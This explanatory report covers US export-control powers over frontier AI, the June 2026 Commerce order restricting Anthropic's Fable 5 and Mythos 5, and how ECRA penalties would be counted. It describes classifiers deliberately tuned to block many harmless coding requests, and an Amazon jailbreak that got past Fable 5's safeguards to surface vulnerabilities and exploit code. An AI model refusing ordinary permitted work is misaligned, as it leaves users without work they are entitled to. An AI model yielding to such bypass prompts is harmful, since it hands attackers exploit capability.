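# Penalties for defying US federal directives on frontier AI, and how they would be enforced

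## Federal directives on frontier AI and the agencies behind them

The United States has no general licensing system for artificial intelligence. Since mid-2026, however, federal agencies have used older powers to control who may use frontier models, and have pressed companies over when to release them. Frontier models are general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability at the time, and a handful of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from foreign nationals unless it first obtained a license. Anthropic obeyed, and Commerce withdrew the order at the end of the month. How the government would treat a developer that refused has not been tested.

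A company's lawyer has to plan for the possibility that the company will refuse a federal directive to switch off a model. The consequences of refusing depend first on whether the directive is a legally binding order.

### Directives, requests and commitments

A directive is a legally binding order from a federal agency to a company. Refusing one breaks the law, whether or not any harm follows. Commerce's June order was a directive based on the powers of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the department that runs export controls on civilian technology with military uses. In guidance to exporters, BIS (2024) said that a company violates the export rules if it goes ahead, without authorization, with a transaction covered by a letter like the June order. BIS treats this like a breach of any other license requirement, with administrative penalties, criminal penalties or both.

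Government requests look similar to directives to the companies that receive them, but their legal footing is different. Later in June the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model, starting with a small group of approved organizations, according to press reports collected by the law firm HSF Kramer. OpenAI complied. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes the company's announcement, which described the limited release as a "short-term step". Neither law firm identifies a legal order behind the request. If there was none, OpenAI could have declined without breaking any rule.

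Declining a request can still hurt a company later. Under Project Guardian, BIS asks companies to watch for transactions with a particular buyer. The request creates no new license requirement, but if a company ships to that buyer without a license and without clearing up the suspicion, BIS will count the warning against it in any later enforcement case. BIS will also credit a company that cooperated, even if the later case concerns something unrelated. BIS wrote this guidance mainly to address the diversion of goods to Russia, but the penalty guidelines it cites apply to BIS administrative cases generally, so a lawyer advising an AI developer would be unwise to dismiss a BIS request as optional.

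A request may also be the last step before a directive. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives asked whether this had happened in June. They wanted to know whether anyone had invited Anthropic to pause or restrict the models voluntarily before the formal order, and how much time had passed between the first expression of concern and the order.

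Voluntary commitments are legally the weakest of these instruments. In September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the result as a continuation of self-regulation. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the signatories have since set a deadline of December 31 for hiring outside auditors and January dates for control standards and board reviews. A company that misses a date breaks its promise to the President but does not, by that fact alone, violate a federal statute.

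Requests and orders are hard to separate in practice, because the officials who make requests are often colleagues of the officials who can issue orders. Under Executive Order 14409, which the President signed on June 2, 2026, developers may give the government early access to new models through a voluntary framework. HSF Kramer concluded that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* goes further and calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. That may be a fair account of the pressure, but the framework is still not a directive. The difference matters in court, where the government has to name the law that the company broke.

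### Model weights and remote access

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes weights as the numerical parameters that a model learns during training, and adds that weights and architecture (the design of the network) together make up the entire functioning model. Anyone with a copy of both can run the model on their own hardware, try to remove its safeguards and pass it to somebody else, and the developer cannot retrieve it.

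Most customers of Anthropic or OpenAI use the models through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another over the internet. The model processes each prompt on computers that the developer or its cloud provider controls, and the customer receives only the answer, not the model's weights, architecture or source code. The developer can close a customer's account at any time.

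To obey an order about weights, a company has to guard a file, but to obey an order that bars foreign nationals from access, it has to know every user's nationality, which few software companies have ever had a reason to collect. Anthropic said that it could not block only foreign users at short notice. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company told customers that the net effect was to disable both models for everyone.

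Remote access does let users extract some of a model's ability. In a technique called distillation, a group of users sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic has itself complained that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, extract capabilities this way. That gives Commerce an argument for treating access like a transfer of the technology. The argument may not succeed, because distillation is laborious and produces a different model, whereas a copy of the weights is the same model.

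### The vocabulary of export control

Commerce issued its June order under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). BIS applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and four terms from those regulations come up often.

A **license** is permission from BIS for a specified transaction. Whether a company needs one depends on the item, where it is going, who will use it and for what. A license requirement is sometimes milder than a ban. But in June, Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Under that rule, BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, which means it will refuse a license unless the applicant persuades it otherwise.

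The legal meaning of **export** is broader than the ordinary one. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) includes any shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner, so uploading a controlled file to a server in Frankfurt is an export, just as shipping a machine there is.

A **deemed export** is a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer from China, working in San Francisco on a visa, reads controlled source code on a colleague's screen, BIS treats that as an export to China. The definition of a release, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 734.15* (2016), includes visual inspection that reveals the technology, as well as spoken or written exchanges. The rule does not cover US citizens, permanent residents and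 certain protected persons, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*. Because AI companies employ many foreign researchers, the rule affects how they share technology within their own offices. Commerce's June order extended to Anthropic's own foreign staff.

An **is-informed letter** is a letter in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a license for specified exports. It states which items or activities are covered, how BIS will review applications and how to apply. The letters are usually not public, and BIS can send one without first publishing a rule, so the recipient may be the only firm in its industry under the restriction. Commerce has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often ahead of public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter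 to Anthropic applied the same instrument to something new, and far more broadly, since it covered every foreign national anywhere.

Lawyers disagree about whether answering a prompt counts as an export. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown regards the June position as novel, and the Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch", but Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible. Despite this doubt, a company that ignores a directive because it expects to win in court risks accumulating penalties if the court disagrees.

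### Which agency can do what

No single agency governs frontier models. The table sets out the main powers and what each agency can do when a company refuses.

| Agency | Legal basis | What it can order | What it can do on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce (BIS) | ECRA and the EAR | A license before export or release to foreign persons | Fine the company; bar it from exporting |
| Justice | Criminal provisions of ECRA and other statutes | Nothing directly; it enforces other agencies' orders | Prosecute willful violations |
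| Department of War and procurement agencies | Procurement law | Terms in government contracts | Exclude the supplier from government work |
| President | Defense Production Act (DPA) | Priority for government orders; information from industry | Seek a court order; prosecute willful refusal |
| President | International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | Limits on dealings with foreign interests in a declared emergency | Fines; prosecution |
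| Pre-release reviewers (NSA, Treasury, CISA, CAISI) | Executive Order 14409 and voluntary agreements | Nothing; they can ask for early access | No penalty of their own |

BIS is the agency most likely to send a developer a binding order, and it can act against a violator without going to a criminal court. Its heaviest administrative sanction is a denial order, which bars a company from taking part in exports under the EAR and bars others from helping it do so.

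The Justice Department handles criminal cases. In June, the Commerce Department raised the prospect of criminal charges in its letter to Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report retold in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. In Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the President told the Attorney General to give priority to cases against people who use AI to break into computers. That instruction does not cover a developer that merely declines to show the government its model.

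As a buyer, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) can write conditions into its contracts. It can also designate a company a supply chain risk, a finding that lets agencies exclude the supplier on national security grounds. The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026, after the company tried to keep limits on how the military could use its models, and Anthropic went to court. A company facing these powers could lose its government business and whatever it earns from contractors who must follow the government's lead.

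Of the President's two statutes, the DPA applies to domestic industry, while IEEPA requires a declared emergency and a foreign interest. The Treasury Department already uses IEEPA to restrict some cloud services to Russia. The statute is an awkward fit for AI models because Congress exempted "informational materials" from it and Treasury has no close equivalent of the is-informed letter, as the Harvard Law Review essay points out.

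The reviewers have the most technical knowledge of the models but the least power over them. Under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough at cyber operations to qualify for review. The NSA, Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly design the framework, under which a developer can give the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it. A separate body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models by agreement with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, and other leading laboratories joined later. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies a major developer's ability to decline to participate as a weakness.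 However, CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, as is BIS.

### Enforcement through older laws

As of early December 2026, no federal statute sets penalties specifically for releasing a frontier model. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive and that the President remained opposed to regulation. Proposals have advanced since then, but none has become law. On December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, though most of its other measures would wait 18 months.

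The executive branch cannot fill the gap by decree. In Executive Order 14409, the President stated that the section on frontier models should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. An essay in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme in that section without relying on an existing statute or getting Congress to pass a new one.

Enforcement therefore relies on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, each of which applies under different conditions. Export law covers foreign persons and foreign destinations, and procurement law covers what the government buys. None of these laws applies on the basis of how dangerous a model is to release. Under an order like the June one, a developer could keep serving the same model to every US citizen and permanent resident without breaking the license requirement, if it were able to identify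 those customers.

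## The June 2026 order to Anthropic, from issue to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company gave Fable 5 strong safeguards so that the general public could use it. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity program. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for risky requests. When a classifier blocked a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

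### From launch to letter

Officials already distrusted Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon and its handling of access to an earlier Mythos model, which it had shared with selected organizations since April. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 more organizations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The White House told reporters that it first threatened export controls over this episode, about two weeks before the June order. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic replied that the company had cut off the telecom firm without any such threat.

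Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, or a way around the safeguards, for Fable 5. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They urged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

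On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the new model, one of them told Axios. A source on the company's side said that on a 1pm Eastern call the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Anthropic left them up. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached the company at 5:21pm, and by about 10pm users had lost access.

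Some later accounts, including Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), say the letter set the 90-minute deadline. The more detailed reporting says the deadline was set in the phone call, so it expired almost three hours before the letter arrived. Anthropic says the order took effect immediately. The timing matters legally because, as far as anyone has reported, Anthropic had only an urgent request at 1pm, which it could decline without breaking a rule, and did not receive a directive until 5:21pm.

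Press reports indicate that a request preceded the order, which four House members had asked about. Anthropic's response to that request is less clear. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic never refused to resolve the issue. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic offered to discuss the bypass but would not take the models down during the discussions. President Trump then personally authorized the restriction, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Quartz (2026).

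### What the letter demanded

In his letter to Amodei, Lutnick wrote, "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the two models. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, quotes the passage. The requirement covered every destination and every foreign person "wherever located", including deemed exports. Anthropic therefore needed Commerce's permission to give access to a hospital in Toronto, a French engineer on a work visa in New York, or its own foreign researchers, many of whom needed the models for their jobs.

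The restriction applied equally to allies and adversaries. Axios reported that Anthropic was already keeping the models from foreign adversaries on its own initiative, so the people who newly lost access were mostly users in friendly countries and foreign nationals living in the United States.

Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that foreign military intelligence users could obtain the models, but did not explain how that might happen. Anthropic had to work out from conversations with officials that the jailbreak was the problem. The suspected Chinese link to Mythos may have mattered as much, and Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported it as a motive for the controls. A company will have trouble proposing a remedy if it does not know which concern prompted an order.

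Lutnick warned that failure to comply would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The Reuters story *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, carried by the Miami Herald, quotes the threat and cites an export control expert who said Commerce had never before used its power over emerging technologies in this way.

### Why an order about foreigners closed the models to everyone

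Anthropic shut out Americans as well because, in its words, "we had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

The company could have blocked connections from abroad, as many websites do. That would have dealt with most foreign destinations, but not with a foreign student in Ohio, whose connection looks the same as a citizen's. A credit card or an email address doesn't prove citizenship either. Business accounts are harder still, because one customer may have thousands of employees of many nationalities, and Anthropic also sold Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. To sort these users, Anthropic would have had to collect identity documents or rely on its customers' staff records, and it had no time to arrange either.

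The penalties also gave a cautious company reason to block everyone, because it risked a violation if it let a foreign user through but only a complaint if it shut out an American. Anthropic blocked all users from both models and left its others running.

The result was also exactly what officials had asked for by telephone at 1pm. Export law gave Commerce no obvious way to order a model off the domestic market, but a license requirement for foreigners had the same effect because the company could not tell which users were foreign. It is unknown whether anyone in the administration planned this. One White House official told Axios, "We never wanted this to happen."

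The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the episode, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies and their customers to evaluate whether they need controls that check nationality. Under a second order of this kind, a company with such controls would keep its American customers, but it could no longer claim that compliance was impossible and would have to protect a great deal of personal data.

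### The dispute over the bypass

The Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 in a way that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Nobody disputes this, but people disagree about how much it mattered.

Anthropic said from the start that the technique did not matter much. In its June 12 statement, the company described it as asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and said the flaws found this way were minor and already known. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models, and three less capable ones, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration.

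Anthropic said Fable 5 had refused such ordinary work because of a "safety margin". It had deliberately tuned the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, so that a request had to look clearly safe to get through. By this account, the Amazon technique unlocked only requests within that margin. Anthropic contrasted it with a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of dangerous behavior, and said that no one had found one for Fable 5.

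Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. She said the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

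Officials described a far worse problem than Anthropic did. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports their claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. If that were right, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would not address the problem, because those models have no comparable abilities to unlock. An administration official similarly told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats, because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set.

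Anthropic has the stronger case on the public evidence. It named the models it tested and reported what each could do, whereas the officials, who mostly spoke anonymously, gave no example of a dangerous capability that the bypass had released. Anthropic is not neutral, and the government may have evidence that it has not published. But the company also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing center, examined both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose supposed failure had led Lutnick to act, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

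A good part of the government's complaint concerned Anthropic's attitude rather than the bypass. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened". Officials told Fox Business that Anthropic had brushed them off and that they had been told Amodei was at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied there was any retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The complaint about attitude may well explain why a request turned into an order within a few hours, though it has no bearing on whether the model was dangerous.

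### Had the government cleared the release?

Anthropic worked with the US government, among others, to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. A source on Anthropic's side told Axios that the company had notified the government several times of the planned June 9 release and that the government did not object. A stronger account, also from Anthropic's side, is that the company received "explicit approval" to deploy Fable, but no document showing an approval has come to light.

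Administration officials say that Anthropic failed to "honor" the President's executive order on frontier models, and several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear this release would be the order's first test case. That is a strange standard, because the President had signed the order only a week before the launch and had given officials 60 days to work out how to decide which models it covered, so Anthropic had no finished process to follow on June 9.

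Who is right matters little for enforcement. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, so an official who approved of Fable 5 in early June was giving an opinion and could not grant a permit. Commerce could still send a letter three days after launch. A developer that submits its model for government testing learns something about the model and perhaps earns some goodwill, but it is not immune from a later directive.

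### The June 26 letter

Talks began at once. In calls that Saturday, Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, represented the government, and co-founder Tom Brown and policy chief Sarah Heck represented Anthropic. Three of the company's senior security and safeguards staff traveled to Washington over the weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday. Herrera and Nolan reported that the two sides had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Officials reportedly insisted on guardrails that no one could bypass, which many security experts believe no AI company can provide.

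Amodei's hands-off role in the negotiations helped reduce friction, according to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz (2026) for *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Lutnick addressed the next letter, dated Friday, June 26, to Brown. It removed the license requirement for Mythos 5 alone, and only for organizations listed in Annex A, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported that the list had more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing earlier in the month, so many partners, especially foreign ones, were still waiting.

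Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. It went to organizations that the government could name and vet, whereas anybody could sign up for Fable 5. Using a list of approved organizations also avoided the nationality problem, because once Commerce had approved an institution together with its foreign staff, Anthropic no longer needed to know which users there were US citizens.

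Lutnick gave up little control. The letter included a right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time" and, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, a right to "reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements". The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

### The withdrawal and its terms

Four days later, on June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access on July 1. Frenkel and Swanson, who saw the letter, reported in The New York Times that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in its models, work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models, and inform the government of malicious activity.

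Anthropic announced the same day that it had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Officials had therefore settled for a guardrail that could still be bypassed. Anthropic also promised to give government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the models' safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release. It would notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work toward a voluntary industry standard.

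Lutnick had restricted two models, but these promises apply to all of Anthropic's future frontier models. They also include early access, the main thing that Executive Order 14409 invites developers to offer voluntarily. Anthropic had cooperated on testing for nearly two years and presented some of the promises as a continuation of that work, so the order was not the only reason for them. Still, the company made them while its two best models were under a license requirement.

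Commerce kept the right to reimpose the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", according to a passage quoted by the law firm Spencer Fane. The firm notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The passage doesn't mention a fine. If Anthropic broke its commitments, the stated consequence would be another license requirement, and the company could face penalties only if it then defied that requirement.

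By September, relations had improved a good deal. "They've done what we asked," Lutnick said of the company in an interview with Axios (*Lutnick*, 2026).

### What the threat achieved, and who paid

The letter secured Anthropic's compliance without a penalty, and Commerce did not have to prove anything to a judge. Anthropic had let the informal deadline pass, but it obeyed the formal order in under five hours while saying publicly that it disagreed. Others in the industry noticed. One person familiar with the matter told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." By the end of the month, OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

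Much of the harm fell on customers, who lost Fable 5 without warning for about 18 days and had no part in the talks that decided when it would return. One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government. Spencer Fane points out that ordinary service contracts provide credits for short outages and termination rights for very long ones, but don't cover an outage of this length. It advises customers to write government action into their contracts and to require a promise of prompt notice. Security teams lost a tool they were using for defense. Fable 5 was also somewhat less useful when it returned, because the new classifier more often flagged harmless coding and debugging requests, which then went to Opus 4.8.

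How much revenue Anthropic lost is not public. Quartz reported that the company's annualized revenue was about $47 billion in early June, which works out to roughly $2.3 billion over 18 days. The direct loss was presumably a modest fraction of that, because the other models stayed on sale and Fable 5 was only three days old. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* reported that many subscribers' plans included the model at no extra charge until June 22. For customers who paid by use, however, Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8.

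The damage to confidence may have been greater. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, warned investors in its prospectus that similar government actions could recur and cause "significant reputational harm", whatever the outcome. A company in that position has strong reasons to settle quickly. One with no share sale ahead and little foreign business might hold out longer.

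Because Anthropic complied, the hardest questions about enforcement remain open. Nobody knows whether the Justice Department would have brought charges, how BIS would have counted violations by a service with millions of users, or how much effort to comply would have been enough. If Anthropic had blocked foreign connections, asked everyone else to declare their citizenship, and kept Fable 5 running for those who said they were American, some foreign nationals would have lied. BIS might have accepted this screening as a reasonable attempt at compliance, or treated every false answer as an unlicensed export.

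The order took effect at 5:21pm on June 12, but Fable 5 kept answering users, surely including foreign nationals, until about 10pm. On a strict reading of the letter, Anthropic needed a license for each of those foreign nationals. Commerce is not known to have pursued the matter.

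## Penalties for breaking an export control order

If Commerce had wanted to punish Anthropic for the foreign users who reached Fable 5 during those five hours, its lawyers would have started with ECRA's penalty section, 50 U.S.C. § 4819. That section sets the same maximum penalties for violating any regulation, order or license issued under the act. For an online service, the maximum fine can be a few million dollars or tens of billions, depending on how the government counts violations.

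### Criminal and civil penalties

A willful violation is a crime. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section, a court can fine the violator up to $1 million and imprison an individual for up to 20 years. BIS's *Penalties* page gives the $1 million as a limit for each violation. Even per violation, that is a small sum for a frontier developer, so executives would worry more about prison. At the annualized revenue that Quartz reported for early June, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 11 minutes.

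Prosecutors would have to prove willfulness, which broadly means that the company knew its conduct was illegal. A developer might argue that it believed a prompt and a reply were not an export, as BIS had advised for years. That argument could help in a criminal trial, but much less in a civil case. Congress put the word "willfully" only in the criminal paragraph, so BIS can fine a company for an export it never intended, including one to a user who lied about being American.

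The maximum civil penalty for each violation is a flat sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Congress set the flat sum at $300,000 in 2018, and inflation adjustments have since raised it to $374,474, according to the eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*, current to August 2026. The 2026 adjustment required the consumer price index for October 2025, which government statisticians could not produce because of the shutdown, so the White House budget director, Vought (2026), told agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to keep using the 2025 amounts. Twice the value is the higher limit for transactions worth more than $187,237, which are common for chipmaking equipment and very rare for chatbot subscriptions.

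BIS can also revoke a company's export licenses and bar it from exporting, after offering it a hearing. A developer that sells only software might not need its licenses at first, but it may need them to install advanced chips in data centers abroad.

A company convicted of a criminal violation also forfeits the property it used to commit the violation, the gross proceeds, and the exported item or technology. Prosecutors could claim foreign users' subscription fees without deducting the cost of serving them, and might try to claim the servers that ran the model. Forfeiture is available only if the company broke a control that Commerce imposed under section 4812 of the same title, so defense lawyers would look closely at the authority behind the order. Commerce can also bar a convicted company from exporting for up to 10 years, even if the conviction was only for lying to federal officials,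 and can extend the bar to its affiliates.

### Who can break an order, and how

Serving a foreign user without a license is the obvious violation. BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* lists many others, several of which require no completed export, such as attempting a violation or conspiring to commit one.

Evasion means acting with intent to get around the rules. A developer might rename a restricted model, or move its foreign accounts to a reseller so that the sales no longer appear in its own books. Making a false statement to BIS is a separate violation, such as when a developer says it has blocked all foreign users but knows it has not. BIS also treats such statements as continuing in effect, so if the block works in June and fails in July, the developer has to correct the record in writing as soon as it learns of the failure. A company also commits a violation if it deletes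 access logs that the rules require it to keep, even if no foreign user ever appeared in them.

These charges can bring substantial fines. In 2021, BIS fined VTA Telecom, the Californian subsidiary of a Vietnamese state-owned company, $1,869,372 for six violations that included evasion and false statements, according to Torres Trade Law's *EAR Enforcement Actions in 2021*. The average was $311,562 per violation.

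The rules apply to any "person", including individuals as well as companies. They also make it unlawful to command, permit or approve a prohibited act, so an executive who tells engineers to leave the model running could personally face charges. Engineers who carried out the instruction would be at some risk too, although a prosecutor would have to show that they acted willfully.

Cloud hosts and resellers face a similar risk. If Amazon, Google or Microsoft had continued to offer Fable 5 abroad after June 12, BIS could have accused the host of exporting the model or of helping Anthropic export it. The rule against selling or servicing an item in connection with a violation applies only to people who know about the violation. Because is-informed letters are usually private, a host might say it had never heard of the order, but hosts could not have said so in June because Anthropic announced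 the order publicly within hours.

### Counting violations of an online service

Suppose a lab receives a letter like Lutnick's but keeps serving 100,000 foreign accounts, each paying $20 a month. After one month it has collected $2 million from them. The table shows the maximum civil fine the law would allow under four ways of counting violations.

| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum for each | Maximum in total |
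|---|---|---|---|
| The whole month of service | 1 | $4 million | $4 million |
| Each contract, if 50 employers bought all the accounts | 50 | $374,474 | $18.7 million |
| Each account | 100,000 | $374,474 | $37.4 billion |
| Each prompt, at 100 per account | 10 million | $374,474 | $3.7 trillion |

The lab's conduct is the same in every row. If the whole month counts as one violation, the limit is twice the fees, or $4 million, because that exceeds the flat sum. If each account counts as a violation, twice the fee is only $40, so the flat sum applies instead, which is more than 9,000 times as large. The total drops below $0.4 million only if BIS charges a single violation worth less than $187,237, such as one foreign researcher's use of the model at work.

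Neither section 4819 nor the BIS penalty rules defines what counts as a violation for a service of this kind, and no BIS case is known to have settled the point. The closest thing to a rule is in BIS's settlement guidelines, where the agency wrote that it will generally charge only the most serious violation per transaction. This would stop BIS from charging a lab three times for the same subscription, but it doesn't establish whether the transaction is the subscription, the monthly payment or the prompt. If the lab refuses to settle, BIS reserves the right to bring every available charge.

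A software case against Microsoft gives some idea of how agencies count violations. On seven occasions in 2016 and 2017, employees of Microsoft's Russian subsidiary caused another Microsoft company to enter into or sell licensing agreements that would give two restricted Russian organizations access to software. BIS (2023) charged one violation for each occasion, not for each person who used the software, and fined Microsoft $624,013.

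The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces economic sanctions, settled with Microsoft on the same day over 1,339 apparent violations. OFAC's count was higher partly because its case covered nearly seven years and several countries, and partly because it used smaller units, counting the activation of software licenses as well as their sale. This approach led to a statutory maximum of about $404.6 million on sales of just over $12 million, according to Eckert Seamans' *Microsoft Agrees to Pay Nearly $3M for Alleged OFAC Sanctions Violations*. Microsoft paid Treasury less than 1% of the maximum.

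The case of SAP, a German software company, is closer to a chatbot because part of it concerned remote use. The Department of Justice found that SAP and its partners had released software to users in Iran more than 20,000 times, and that SAP's cloud businesses had given about 2,360 Iranian users access. Some senior executives knew that nobody was filtering out Iranian downloads. Treasury counted only 190 apparent violations, according to Willkie (2021), so it cannot have counted every user or every download. Most of the downloads went to 14 companies, so Treasury may have counted something closer to orders or contracts.

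A lab's lawyers would cite both cases, but the cases are limited as precedents. Microsoft and SAP reported themselves and settled, so no judge ruled on how the violations were counted. OFAC did treat SAP's sale of cloud subscriptions as a violation, but it was applying sanctions law. When BIS announced its own settlement with SAP, it described exports of software, upgrades and patches, so the case is weak evidence of how BIS would count users who only log in.

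Counting violations by agreement would lower the maximum penalty for a lab whose customers are mostly large employers, as the second row of the table shows. It would make little difference for a lab with mostly individual subscribers, because each subscriber accepts a separate agreement, and 100,000 agreements bring the maximum back to $37.4 billion.

### How BIS arrives at a fine

Most companies settle, so BIS rarely has to defend a maximum penalty. BIS's *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases* explains how its Office of Export Enforcement chooses a starting amount, which it then raises or lowers. The starting amount depends on whether the company reported itself and whether the office's director considers the case egregious, meaning particularly serious. For the lab with 100,000 foreign accounts, the starting amount could be as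 high as the following:

| Type of case | The lab reported itself | BIS found out another way |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | $1 million | $2 million |
| Egregious, counted as one violation | $2 million | $4 million |
| Egregious, counted per account | $18.7 billion | $37.4 billion |

In an ordinary case, the number of violations hardly affects the starting amount, because BIS bases it on the value of the transactions, and the fees total $2 million however they are divided. In an egregious case, BIS works from the statutory maximum, so the number of violations becomes decisive.

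Officials decide whether a case is egregious mainly by looking at willfulness, how much the company knew, and the harm to national security or foreign policy. They ask whether the company had prior notice that its conduct was illegal and whether senior managers were involved. A written order establishes both. A lab whose chief executive has received a letter naming its model, as Amodei did, can't plausibly claim, as an ordinary exporter might, that it misread a technical category or didn't realize its product was controlled.

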